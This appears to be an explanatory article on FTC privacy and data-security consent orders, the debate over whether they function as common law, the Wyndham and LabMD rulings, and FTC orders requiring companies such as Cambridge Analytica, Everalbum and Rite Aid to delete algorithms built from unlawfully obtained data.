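# FTC consent orders as a "common law" for data and AI

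## FTC consent orders and the argument that they work as common law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency and also enforces competition law. Congress created it in 1914 and in 1938 gave it power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans these practices. Since the late 1990s the agency has used Section 5 to police how companies handle personal data, and more recently how they build and sell AI systems. It has done so mostly through settlements with individual companies, called consent orders, in which a company accepts binding duties without admitting liability. When a court enters the settlement, lawyers usually call it a consent decree.

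Because companies settle, judges have had few chances to rule on what Section 5 requires of a business that holds personal data. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the settlements together are the functional equivalent of common law, which develops case by case through precedents, earlier decisions that later decision-makers must follow or at least account for. The argument matters most to companies that have never signed an order and want to know what the agency would treat as unlawful.

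### Section 5 and the shortage of rules

Deception is one of the two kinds of wrong that Section 5 covers. In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or choose. A clear example is a retailer that promises to keep customer data private and then sells it.

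The FTC Act defines a practice as unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or to competition. The test does not depend on what the company said, so the FTC can charge a company that made no promise.

Neither test mentions passwords, encryption or consent screens. The FTC could supply such detail through general rules, but Congress made that slow in 1975, when the Magnuson-Moss Act added Section 18 to the FTC Act. Section 18 has since been the agency's only way to write rules on unfair or deceptive practices under that Act. The agency must have reason to believe that a practice is prevalent, define it "with specificity", and offer informal hearings at which interested parties have limited rights of cross-examination. Beth DeSimone and Amy Mudge, two practitioners quoted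 by Solove and Hartzog, wrote in 2010 that the process was so burdensome that the agency had not undertaken it in 32 years. Separate statutes let the FTC write rules on children's online data and on customer data at financial institutions. For most other personal data, it relied on individual cases to signal what it wanted.

### How a case proceeds

A case begins with an investigation, which the FTC normally keeps non-public and which consumer complaints or press reports often prompt. The Commission, the panel that heads the agency, can issue a civil investigative demand, which compels a company to hand over documents, give testimony or answer written questions. If staff conclude that the company should change its conduct, they draft a complaint (the FTC's statement of what the company did and why that broke the law) and a proposed order. The Commission may proceed once it has "reason to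 believe" that someone is violating or has violated the law, which is a lower standard than proof.

The company can then contest the charges before an administrative law judge, appeal to the full Commission, and after that go to a federal court of appeals. The FTC can also bypass its own tribunal and ask a federal district court for an injunction.

A company that prefers to settle signs a consent agreement, in which it admits no liability, accepts an order and gives up judicial review. If the Commission accepts the agreement, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires it to place the agreement, the complaint and the order on the public record for comment for 30 days, unless it sets another period. The Commission then decides whether to make the order final. No judge therefore tests the facts or the legal theory in an administrative settlement.

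The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but a federal court can impose a civil penalty for each violation of a final order. The maximum was $16,000 per violation when Solove and Hartzog wrote and is now $53,088, according to the online federal rulebook, eCFR, in *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). Agencies normally raise these maximums every year for inflation, but the White House budget director, Russell Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told them to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had left them without the October 2025 price data they needed. In 2012 Google, whose revenue the year before was $37.9 billion, paid $22.5 million for breaching an earlier order, which was then the FTC's largest privacy fine.

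### What an order contains and whom it binds

Most orders draw on a common stock of terms, which Solove and Hartzog catalogued.

| Term | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Stop the conduct described in the complaint and not repeat it | Frostwire, a file-sharing software company, could no longer misrepresent whether users' downloads were public |
| Deletion | Destroy wrongly collected data, or stop using it | Aspen Way, a rent-to-own business, had to delete data it had gathered with monitoring and location-tracking technology |
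| Privacy or security programme | Identify risks, train staff, put someone in charge and evaluate the programme regularly | Google, after a complaint about its Buzz social network |
| Outside assessment | Have an independent professional assess compliance, often every two years | Facebook, MySpace and Path |
| Record-keeping and reports | Keep records, report to the FTC and notify it of changes such as a merger | Skidekids, a children's website, had to keep records for eight years; most of its other duties ran for five |
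| Payment or redress | Pay a penalty, refund customers or repair a product | ChoicePoint, a data broker, paid more than $5 million in consumer redress |

The deletion term has since expanded to cover algorithms as well as data. The orders also vary in length. Of the 154 that Solove and Hartzog analysed for duration, 86 had at least some terms that lasted 20 years. According to them, businesses fear this long supervision more than any fine.

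Companies still sign consent orders because litigation is expensive and, where no fine is in prospect, winning saves little money. Settling also spares them an admission of wrongdoing. In 2014, courts gave the FTC's reading of the statute substantial deference, and a company that litigated risked creating an adverse precedent. Ignoring a case could cost more than settling. In one lawsuit, several defendants settled for $67,000, while a co-defendant received a default judgment of $428,085. David Vladeck, a former director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, told Solove and Hartzog that staff "wouldn't bring a close case to the Commission" on data security. If so, the high settlement rate partly reflects strong cases, and the settlements show little about where the boundary of lawful conduct lies, since conduct near it never becomes a case.

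The Supreme Court held in *United States v. ITT Continental Baking* (1975) that courts should construe a consent order, for enforcement purposes, "basically as a contract". It had explained in *United States v. Armour* (1971) that parties enter consent decrees after careful negotiation over precise terms. Under the FTC's rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 1999), a consent order has the same force against the company that signed it as an order the agency won in a contested case. Other companies owe no duties under it.

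Congress similarly distinguished litigated orders from consent orders when it decided who could face civil penalties. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(m)(1)(B), the FTC may seek penalties from companies that engage in a practice with actual knowledge that it is unlawful, but only if the agency has already litigated a case against another party in its own tribunal, found the practice unfair or deceptive, and issued a final order "other than a consent order". To establish that knowledge, the agency can send companies a Notice of Penalty Offenses, which, according to FTC guidance, lists conduct condemned in litigated orders. A business that copies conduct condemned only in someone else's settlement may still face its own Section 5 case, but that settlement cannot be the basis for a penalty under this provision.

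### From settlements to common law

Solove and Hartzog acknowledge that consent orders are technically contracts and don't bind anyone else as precedent. They argue that the orders work as common law in practice, starting from the fact that there is little else to consult. Of the 154 privacy complaints they reviewed, only six had no accompanying settlement. Only one case had produced a judicial opinion, *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), in which a federal appeals court broadly supported the agency's authority to act against a company that had wrongfully collected and passed on confidential information. Two contested cases, one against the hotel group Wyndham, were still pending.

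The argument starts from the FTC's practice of publishing each complaint with its settlement, which former officials described to Solove and Hartzog as deliberate signalling. Toby Levin, a senior FTC attorney until 2005, said that the intended audience was "every similarly situated company". If an industry failed to take notice, the agency might bring more cases or send warning letters. Joel Winston, a former associate director of its privacy division, said that the FTC can pursue only a small fraction of violators, so it picks cases that will influence the rest. His account is consistent with the agency's record of about ten privacy complaints a year since 1997 and a privacy division of roughly 46 staff. This is the best supported part of the argument, because the people who designed the signals confirmed their purpose.

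The next premise is that the FTC is consistent, since its orders are useful signals only if it stands by them. Levin recalled that internal memoranda proposing a new case would typically cite earlier complaints and consent orders as precedent. In a public letter about its settlement with the retailer Sears, the FTC cited two earlier orders to show that it was treating like cases alike. Solove and Hartzog add that the many practitioners who study the orders had noted hardly any inconsistencies. This evidence is thinner, because outsiders cannot read the internal memoranda, the agency rarely cites one settlement in another, and Winston acknowledged that the Commission generally does not cite consent orders as legal precedent in formal proceedings. The lack of noted inconsistencies also proves less when almost nobody litigates, because litigants have the most reason to look for them.

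The third premise is that lawyers treat the orders as precedent. Christopher Wolf, who led the privacy practice at the law firm Hogan Lovells, said that he read every consent order as soon as it appeared and often referred clients to conduct that had triggered FTC action. After moving into private practice, Winston was surprised by how intensely firms studied each complaint and order, down to single words. Vladeck said that lawyers defending companies in FTC proceedings often cited earlier complaints and orders, and that it made sense to do so. The orders also have influence beyond the agency, since every state has its own consumer protection statute and many of those statutes direct courts to FTC interpretations. Wolf, Winston and Vladeck all worked at the FTC or advised companies about it, so their accounts are better evidence of how specialists treat the orders than of how a small firm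 with no privacy lawyer does.

From these premises Solove and Hartzog conclude that the settlements function as common law. This conclusion depends on their view of precedent, which they call "largely a practice that is held together by custom and norms". If precedent only requires that a decision-maker be consistent and that others rely on its decisions, FTC settlements plausibly qualify. The argument is weaker if precedent also requires an authority that can hold the decision-maker to it. Solove and Hartzog note that appellate courts reinforce precedent by reversing lower courts that depart from it. No court does this when the FTC departs from one of its own settlements.

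### Four patterns, with data security as the example

Solove and Hartzog also cite the content of the orders as evidence. They argue that the FTC's demands developed in four ways familiar from the history of common law, in reply to critics who had accused the agency of acting at random, especially on data security.

The clearest is a movement from general standards to specific ones. Early security cases held companies to their own promises, which were often no more exact than a commitment to "reasonable" protection. To show that a company had fallen short, the FTC had to describe what had gone wrong, and over many complaints the descriptions accumulated into a long list of failings. Companies had:

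- stored sensitive data in plain text, or kept it after they had stopped needing it;
- left websites open to well-known attacks such as SQL injection, in which an intruder enters database commands through a web page;
- accepted common passwords, or failed to lock accounts after repeated failed logins;
- neglected to train employees, or to bind contractors to protect data;
- thrown records into unsecured dumpsters;
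- in the case of the phone maker HTC, set up no process for outside researchers to report vulnerabilities.

The list resembles the detailed federal security rule for health data, and parts of it track the rule for financial institutions. Solove and Hartzog compare the process to negligence law, where courts decide what "reasonable care" means by looking at what careful people in a trade customarily do. This method suits security because experts agree on many bad practices. Solove and Hartzog found no comparable agreement, and no specific FTC standard, on how companies should obtain consent or how they may use data. Even for security, a reader cannot tell from the list which failings would have broken the law alone, because the FTC typically charged several "taken together".

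A second pattern is that the FTC uses norms and best practices to judge the quality of companies' disclosures and security. A company might technically disclose what it did and still face FTC action because the disclosure was poor. Sears described its tracking software in a dense user agreement, which the agency considered inadequate for a program that monitored nearly all of a customer's internet activity. The social network Path told users that it collected certain information "such as" their internet address and browser type. The FTC considered the examples misleading because the app also collected users' contacts. The agency made the same kind of judgment about security in its case against ChoicePoint, which checked the identity of its data buyers but, according to the complaint, accepted contradictory documents.

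Over time the FTC also set baseline protections that apply whatever a company has promised, even if it has promised nothing. Two complaints over customer data exposed on file-sharing networks show the change. The FTC alleged deception by Franklin's Budget Car Sales, a car dealer, based on the company's privacy policy. It described very similar failings in its complaint against EPN, but alleged unfairness and made no reference to a privacy policy. It had also alleged unfairness in 2005 against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, which had neither promised good security nor fallen under a statute that required it.

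The last pattern is indirect liability, where a company is held responsible for harm that occurs through someone else. Vision I Properties supplied shopping-cart software to small online stores and shared the customer data the software collected, contrary to the stores' privacy policies. The FTC called this unfair, although Vision I had broken no promise of its own. In a later case, it charged DesignerWare with giving others the means to commit unfair practices. Tort and copyright law contain similar doctrines, which Solove and Hartzog treat as support for their comparison to common law.

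These patterns are stronger evidence that the FTC's consent orders are not random than that they function as law. An agency that learns from its cases will tend to become more specific and ambitious whether or not anyone is entitled to rely on what it did before.

### What they conceded and what they proposed

Solove and Hartzog list several ways settlements fall short of court judgments. Investigations are often secret until the settlement appears, and interested outsiders cannot file briefs as they can in an appeal. A company may sign to avoid publicity even if it could have won. The terms may suit that company and others of its size but not the rest of the industry, and the agency could in theory press small companies into orders that it then cites as examples to large ones. They respond that the public can comment on settlements, that commissioners issue statements explaining their votes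 or dissents, and that the FTC had pursued Google, Facebook and Microsoft. They compare public comments to outside briefs in an appeal, which is generous because commenters address the same agency that negotiated the settlement.

Solove and Hartzog also wanted the FTC to go further and build its regime on what consumers expect. They cited a survey by Joseph Turow and colleagues in which 75 percent of respondents wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other websites and companies. If people hold such beliefs, a company can mislead them without making a false statement. Solove and Hartzog therefore suggested that the agency recognise "deceptive effect" alongside deceptive intent, and require companies to take reasonable steps to correct common mistakes. They admitted that this did not fit easily with parts of the FTC's 1983 policy statement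 on deception, which refer to what a seller knew or intended.

The agency would also consider the whole product, not just the privacy policy, as it had begun to do. In the HTC case, it treated an unticked box marked "Add location data" as a promise that the phone would not send the user's location. Finally, common industry practices would become default rules, and a company could depart from them only by giving very explicit notice. An app without a privacy policy might then be deceptive for that reason alone, and a company might have to substantiate its privacy claims in advance, as advertisers already must for objective claims about their products.

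## Whether a settlement can guide companies that did not sign it

An FTC consent order binds only the company that signs it, but Solove and Hartzog expect other companies to learn from it, much as lawyers learn from decided cases. Critics reply that an accusation settled without a trial is not a precedent, that the settlement gives other companies too little warning to satisfy due process, and that the FTC should set its standards through some other procedure.

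### Accusations and precedents

In *Indictments Do Not a Common Law Make*, Szoka (2014) compared FTC complaints to criminal indictments because the Commission can issue a complaint with only "reason to believe" that a company broke the law. Commissioner Thomas Rosch called this a low threshold in 2010. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that the decision to issue a complaint was a preliminary step that courts do not review. If the company then settles, the FTC never has to meet a higher standard.

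A 2014 case against Apple, over purchases that children made inside apps, illustrates the problem. Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented, arguing that the agency should have studied how consumers reacted to different disclosures before it charged the company. Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill replied that the law required only reason to believe that Apple had broken it. Szoka accepts that they were right about the law. But under that standard, the settlement shows only that a majority thought the charge worth bringing, and readers cannot assume that the evidence would have met the full test for unfairness.

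Courts also explain their decisions when a defendant wins, and those decisions show others what they may safely do. FTC settlements include no such decisions. If staff investigate a company, conclude that its security was good enough and close the file, its competitors usually won't hear about it.

Solove and Hartzog can concede much of this, since their claim is about how the settlements function. A defence lawyer who reads a prosecutor's indictments for fifteen years will learn a lot about which conduct leads to charges, even if no case goes to trial. The lawyer can use that knowledge to advise clients, but it concerns the prosecutor's habits, and clients cannot require the prosecutor to follow them.

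In *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security*, Manne and Sperry object to the content of the settlements as well as their status. Civil courts also decide data security cases, so the settlements can be compared with an actual common law. They expect the FTC's process to produce substantially different law from the courts' because it differs so much from civil litigation.

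The best reply is that the difference is desirable. In *The Scope and Potential of FTC Data Protection*, Hartzog and Solove (2014) defended the agency's work on privacy and security as essential and argued that it could use its powers more broadly than it had. Tort and contract claims focus on monetary or physical injury, whereas the FTC can apply a more flexible definition of harm. This is a good defence of the FTC's results, but it concedes Manne and Sperry's main point, because if the settlements cover harms for which the common law offers no remedy, they resemble it in method at most.

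### Fair notice in the Wyndham and LabMD cases

Due process requires fair notice, which means that a party must be able to know what the law demands before the government penalises it. The FTC sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers broke into its network three times and exposed the data of about 619,000 customers. The agency alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points, left some customer files unencrypted and let some users keep factory-set passwords. Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case, arguing that the FTC had no authority over cybersecurity and had not given fair notice because it had never told companies which practices it required.

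In 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments. On notice, it reasoned that companies are entitled to know an agency's interpretation of a law with "ascertainable certainty" when courts defer to that interpretation. But Wyndham had repeatedly argued that the FTC had no interpretation worthy of deference and that judges should read the statute for themselves. The court agreed to do so, and concluded that Wyndham was therefore owed notice only of what the statute meant. The standard for such notice is low when a civil law regulates business. In a passage quoted on TeachPrivacy, Solove's blog, the court considered notice sufficient if a company "can reasonably foresee that a court could construe its conduct" as unlawful.

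The court then explained that the FTC's complaints can inform other companies, because they show that commissioners think certain practices fail the statute's weighing of costs and benefits. It compared the allegations against Wyndham with those in a 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions, a card payment processor, and found five close parallels. It considered consent orders of little use for working out what Section 5 requires, since companies admit nothing in them and the terms govern future conduct. The judges recognised that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have read either kind of document. When they asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to look to them for guidance, its lawyer could offer no example. Wyndham, however, had not claimed to be unaware of these documents.

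Both sides found support in the ruling. Solove wrote that the court had reached a conclusion similar to his and Hartzog's. A commentary on JD Supra, a website for legal analysis, called it a split decision because the court had refused to treat settlements with unrelated companies as standards for judging Wyndham. Semendyai (2016) took a middle position, arguing that companies receive fair notice from the complaints but not from the orders. This view fits the opinion best, because the court used complaints as evidence of what a company could foresee, which is much weaker than treating them as precedent.

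The Third Circuit did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair, or how much notice a company would need if a court deferred to the FTC. Wyndham settled later in 2015, so no court answered either question in its case.

LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, fought the FTC's case against it to the end. Its billing manager had used the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. A data security firm found the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, the firm arranged for the FTC to receive the file. An administrative law judge dismissed the FTC's complaint because the agency had not proved substantial injury. The full Commission reversed that decision in 2016 and ordered LabMD to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

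In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit vacated the FTC's order because it did not require LabMD to stop any specific practice. The court considered what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce it. The FTC would allege that LabMD's programme lacked some measure, x, and the two sides' experts would disagree about whether a reasonable programme needs x. Because the order doesn't mention x, the judge would have no basis for choosing between them and could not find a violation by clear and convincing evidence. If the judge required x anyway, the FTC could return to ask for y and then z, until the court was in effect managing LabMD's business.

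The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's failings were unfair, and ruled only on whether the order was enforceable. It did not decide whether careless security violates Section 5, or whether LabMD had fair notice that it might. The order also came from a contested case, not a settlement. The judges suggested that a narrow order to stop employees installing unauthorised programs could have been easy to enforce.

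The two rulings are compatible because a statute that covers the whole economy can be general, but an order that exposes one company to penalties for each violation has to be precise. The Eleventh Circuit also wrote in *LabMD* that once a tribunal has ruled a practice unfair, the practice becomes in effect an addendum to Section 5. This bears on the common-law comparison because it implies that litigation adds to the law, but that a settlement reached without such a ruling does not.

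The FTC changed its orders after *LabMD*. *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice* (Becker 2020) reports that the agency's 2019 security orders avoided the word "reasonable" in their main operative terms. They instead required specific safeguards against the problems in each complaint, such as yearly training, access controls and encryption. The complaints, however, still accused companies of failing to provide "reasonable" security. Companies that did not sign the orders can therefore learn more from them than they could when the Third Circuit dismissed them as guides.

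### Other ways to set the standard

The FTC may work case by case because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947) that agencies can choose between general rules and individual cases. Qing (2022), in *Governing Information Privacy*, considers the FTC's "enforcement as regulation" a proper use of this choice and a way around procedures that made privacy rules nearly impossible to issue. Most critics accept that the agency has the choice but think it has chosen badly.

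Hurwitz (2015), in *The FTC's (un)Common Law Approach to Cybersecurity*, saw both good and bad reasons to prefer individual cases. More broadly, he argued that ad hoc enforcement lacks features that make common-law rules legitimate and raises due process concerns. He suggested that the FTC instead treat a company's lack of a data security policy as an unfair practice in itself. A company could then tell at once whether it complied, and the FTC could charge it with deception if it published a policy and broke it. But the proposal leaves open how good the policy must be, which is what companies most want to know.

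Wright, who had dissented in the Apple case, wanted formal guidelines for a different part of Section 5, its ban on unfair methods of competition. In *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2014), he and his adviser Jan Rybnicek argued that a century of individual cases had failed to define that ban. Almost all disputes had ended in settlements, which do not help the public tell lawful conduct from unlawful and which the FTC generally does not treat as binding. The same reasoning applies to privacy, where settlements are just as common. An agency can withdraw guidelines, however. In 2021 the FTC rescinded a statement of principles on unfair competition that it had adopted in 2015.

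R Street, a free-market think tank, published a more drastic proposal. In *Reforming the Federal Trade Commission Through Better Process*, Struble (2017) cited a count of 1,524 settlements in 2,092 FTC enforcement actions over two decades. He argued that a settlement benefits both parties but deprives everyone else of the guidance a judgment would have supplied. He wanted Congress to prohibit consent decrees unless the company admitted liability on at least one charge and the FTC explained how the conduct broke the law. Settlements would then work like plea bargains and, in his view, bind the Commission in later cases.

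The required explanation is the more attractive part of this proposal because it would give outsiders the reasoning they now lack without burdening the company much. The admission is harder to justify because customers could use it in their own lawsuits. More companies would then fight rather than settle, and an agency with a small privacy staff would bring fewer cases. Struble welcomes more litigation, including more FTC defeats, because defeats clarify the law's limits. Whether consumers would benefit depends on how many violations the agency would have to leave alone in the meantime.

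Becker mainly proposed that Congress adopt an existing private security standard as a minimum and let the FTC write additional rules where an industry or a new threat required them. As a fallback if Congress did nothing, Becker recommended that companies use the 30-day comment period on proposed orders to ask what the FTC expected. The agency posts replies to comments, so specific questions might get it to give reasons that a settlement omits. Asking questions this way needs no new law, but the FTC can answer vaguely. A company may also hesitate to ask in public whether its own practice is illegal, though a trade association could ask more safely.

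### The end of judicial deference

In 2014, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under the Supreme Court's decision in *Chevron* (1984). The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. A company with a good legal argument against the FTC therefore has less reason to settle than it had in 2014.

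In *LabMD*, the Eleventh Circuit gave "some deference" to the FTC's judgment that a practice is unfair, relying on a 1986 Supreme Court case about the FTC rather than on *Chevron*. *Loper Bright* did not settle how much of that deference remains. Litigation remains expensive. According to Szoka, Wyndham spent $5 million on legal costs during the investigation, before the FTC sued.

The change also weakens the companies' argument for stricter notice. The Third Circuit tied the stricter standard to cases in which courts defer to an agency. If judges always interpret Section 5 themselves, the Third Circuit's reasoning implies that companies are owed only the lower level of notice that Wyndham received. The change also makes settlements a less reliable guide to what a court will hold, though they still indicate whom the FTC is likely to pursue.

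### Convergence on data security

All of these proposals assume that companies do not know what the law expects of them. McGeveran (2019), in *The Duty of Data Security*, called this "balderdash". He compared seven sets of security requirements from public law, such as federal rules for particular industries, consumer protection law and state security statutes, with seven from private sources, such as industry standards, professional certifications and contracts. He found that they converge on a single duty to assess risks, take precautions in proportion to those risks and to the company's resources, run a system to ensure compliance, and avoid practices that experts widely condemn. McGeveran had signed a brief against the Chamber of Commerce's position in *LabMD*, so he was not neutral, but the range of his sources makes the finding hard to dismiss.

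Hartzog and Solove claim that the FTC has mostly enforced widespread industry norms against the most egregious offenders. If so, a company that follows those norms faces little risk of enforcement, even if it never reads a settlement. Becker is less reassured because the FTC usually acts after a breach, when it is easy to identify a measure that would have prevented it. LabMD had firewalls, staff training and password controls, but the FTC still brought a case against it.

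The convergence makes the settlements less important as a source of law, because a company could learn the same duty elsewhere. McGeveran's finding also covers only security. He set aside how companies collect, use and disclose personal data, so the finding does not help outsiders with those questions.

It is also hard to tell whether settlements change the conduct of companies that did not sign them. McGeveran says companies already shape their security around what regulators expect. But if fourteen sets of requirements are much the same, a company that improves its security may be responding to a state statute or a bank's contract terms rather than to a settlement. Solove and Hartzog's interviews with lawyers showed that specialists read the orders closely, but not that their clients act on them. A proper test would compare companies' security before and after a competitor settled with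 the FTC, and separate the settlement's effect from everything else that pushed them to make the same changes.

### A password case read from outside

Suppose a small online retailer has never signed an order, and some of its employees log in from home with default passwords. Its lawyer reads the complaint against CardSystems, which alleged, among other failings, that the company did not use strong passwords to keep hackers out. The lawyer also reads an older-style order, which required a programme of "reasonable safeguards".

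The lawyer can infer that the FTC regards weak passwords as a security failing and that the retailer risks an investigation, especially after a breach. After the Wyndham ruling, the retailer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen liability. The FTC's 2007 guide for businesses also recommends strong passwords and warns that hackers try default ones early. Replacing the passwords would cost little, which counts against the retailer under a test that weighs harm against the cost of preventing it.

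But the lawyer cannot conclude that weak passwords alone are illegal, because the FTC charged CardSystems with several failings taken together. The lawyer also cannot tell what would be enough. In its complaint against LabMD, the FTC listed regular password changes, a ban on reusing passwords and two-factor authentication (a second check, such as a code sent to a phone) as examples of common measures, but did not say whether any one of them would be sufficient. Such details also go out of date. In 2017 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that publishes security guidelines, advised against making users change their passwords at regular intervals.

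The order is an even less certain guide to the retailer's duties. Struble points out that a settlement can contain essentially any remedy the company will accept, including some the FTC could not have won in litigation. An obligation to hire an outside assessor may therefore reflect the bargain with one company rather than what Section 5 requires of everyone. If the FTC later sued the retailer, it would have to prove its case from the beginning. The Eleventh Circuit noted that even when the agency uses an order it won in a contested case to seek penalties from a company that was not a party, that company can still dispute both the facts behind the order and the conclusion that the practice was unfair.

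## Orders to delete algorithms and other duties placed on AI companies

The FTC has obtained algorithmic disgorgement mainly through settlements. This remedy requires a company to delete models or algorithms that it built from unlawfully obtained data or used unlawfully. When *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reviewed these orders, no court had ruled on the remedy and no company had challenged the FTC's authority to impose it.

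### Why the FTC deletes models as well as data

A trained model keeps working after its owner deletes the training data, which mattered in the first case, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. *Opinion of the Commission* (2019), by Commissioner Noah Phillips, describes how the company and an app developer, Aleksandr Kogan, recruited Facebook users to take surveys in 2014. Kogan used the first participants' answers to train an algorithm that predicted personality from the pages people had "liked". He could then score the participants' Facebook friends, who had answered no questions. The app collected data from 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million of their friends.

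Half the participants at first refused access to their Facebook data, so the app began promising not to download their names or other identifiable information, but it still collected their Facebook user IDs. A company that deleted only the Facebook data could have kept the algorithm and continued scoring voters.

FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter argued in 2021 that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm developed with it. She wanted companies to conclude that training AI on such data was "not worth it". Fines alone may not have that effect. In 2019 the FTC fined Google $170 million over children's data on YouTube and fined Facebook $5 billion over its privacy controls, but let both companies keep their models. Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that the YouTube fine would not take away the value that the data had added to Google's predictive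 algorithm. He later called deletion an "important course correction", according to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology.

Deleting a model can also prevent further harm. The model may still reveal information from a dataset after the dataset is deleted. Wilf-Townsend cites Google researchers who extracted more than 10,000 verbatim training examples from ChatGPT. A model can also draw sensitive inferences about people whose data its developer never collected.

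### The legal basis and the loss of money remedies

Slaughter based the remedy on the Commission's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". In the Cambridge Analytica opinion, Phillips cited Supreme Court decisions that allow the Commission to also prevent practices similar to the one it has condemned. He did not explain why this power extends to destroying an algorithm.

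In federal court, the FTC usually seeks injunctions under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. For decades it also used that section to make companies repay consumers or surrender profits. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), holding that Section 13(b) does not authorise such payments for past conduct. In a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, law professor Margot Kaminski suggested that commissioners may have been building a replacement as they lost other tools.

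The timing supports only part of this suggestion. The Cambridge Analytica order and the proposed settlement with the photo app company Everalbum both came before *AMG*, so the decision cannot explain where the remedy came from. It may explain why the FTC used the remedy more often afterwards, although the agency could still obtain money in some cases. It could seek civil penalties in children's privacy cases, and the antivirus company Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million in 2024.

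Calling model deletion "disgorgement" creates a legal difficulty. Traditional disgorgement takes away gains that a wrong caused, and courts must keep it in proportion to those gains. An order to delete a whole model involves no such calculation. Wilf-Townsend argues that the remedy survives *AMG* because it takes no money and applies only to future use of the model. That argument is persuasive, but it is hard to reconcile with Slaughter's rationale. In court, the FTC would have a stronger case if it argued that continued use would cause harm than if it argued that the company should lose its past profit.

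### How the deletion clause spread

The FTC issued the Cambridge Analytica order by ruling against the company on undisputed facts, not by consent, although Wilf-Townsend cites it as a consent order. The company had filed for bankruptcy and never answered the complaint, which under FTC rules waived its right to contest the charges (FTC 2019). Only Kogan and the company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled, and they too had to destroy algorithms derived from the data.

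A Commission opinion is stronger precedent than a settlement, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material*. But that status adds little support for deletion orders here, because nobody contested the deletion clause and the opinion only describes it.

The table compares the clause across eight cases. The first two entries come from the FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica and its *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Wilf-Townsend and Lee, 2025) quotes or describes the others.

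| Case | Conduct the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceptive collection of Facebook data | Work product, including "algorithms or equations", that originated "in whole or in part" from the data |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Deception about face recognition and photo deletion | Models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using app users' biometric information |
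| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Collection of children's data without proper parental notice or consent | Models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using the children's data |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Similar violations by an education platform | Nearly the same wording as for WW |
| Ring, 2023 | Staff and contractor access to customers' private videos | Models developed from reviewing and annotating recordings, "unless such deletion is technically infeasible" |
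| Rite Aid, 2023 | Unfair use of face recognition in shops | Data, models or algorithms derived "in whole or in part" from customers' photos and videos |
| X-Mode, 2024 | Unlawful handling of location data | Any "model, algorithm or derived data" developed wholly or partly with specified data |
| Avast, 2024 | Sale of browsing data after promising to block tracking | "Models, algorithms, or software" based on the data |

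Most of these clauses apply however small the unlawful share of the data was, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule. Everalbum's order went further by covering models built with any app user's biometric information, even though the FTC acknowledged that the app had not automatically switched on face recognition for users in three states and the European Union. The company could keep face embeddings, which are numerical descriptions of faces, if the users concerned gave express consent within 90 days, but the model clause had no such exception.

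The FTC also began to extend the clause beyond the company that signed the order. Rite Aid had to tell anyone who had received its photos or videos to delete them and any models derived from them. According to Lee, two of three settlements in 2024 similarly required companies to pass on deletion instructions, and one of those instructions covered models. The latest orders in Wilf-Townsend's survey, from January 2025, use similar wording against the location data brokers Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026) recommends data deletion and disgorgement where a company obtained data unlawfully.

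Companies cannot predict from these cases when the FTC will order them to delete models, even though the consistent wording might suggest that a rule is forming and the FTC said in 2022 that it was considering the remedy for a formal regulation. On 31 May 2023 the agency announced actions against Ring, which had to delete models, and its parent company, Amazon, which did not. The FTC accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's Alexa recordings and using them to train voice recognition, but let it keep its existing models. Amazon only had to stop using recordings for training once the law required their deletion. The FTC also appears to have left model deletion out of its January 2025 settlement with the video game company Cognosphere, although it alleged that some of the company's data collection was unlawful.

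Bargaining may explain this, since a company with a very valuable model has more reason to refuse a settlement that would destroy it. The deletion clause looks more like a template that the FTC uses when it can than a rule it applies to similar cases. Unlike the FTC's data security orders, the clause has not become more specific. The orders that include it still do not set out how much unlawful data justifies deletion or how closely the data must be connected to the model's value.

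Other enforcers have copied the deletion remedy in FTC settlements, even if the agency itself applies it unevenly. Texas asked a court to order Meta to destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully captured biometric data, though the eventual settlement did not require it. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model built with illegally obtained data.

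### Rite Aid and two kinds of disgorgement

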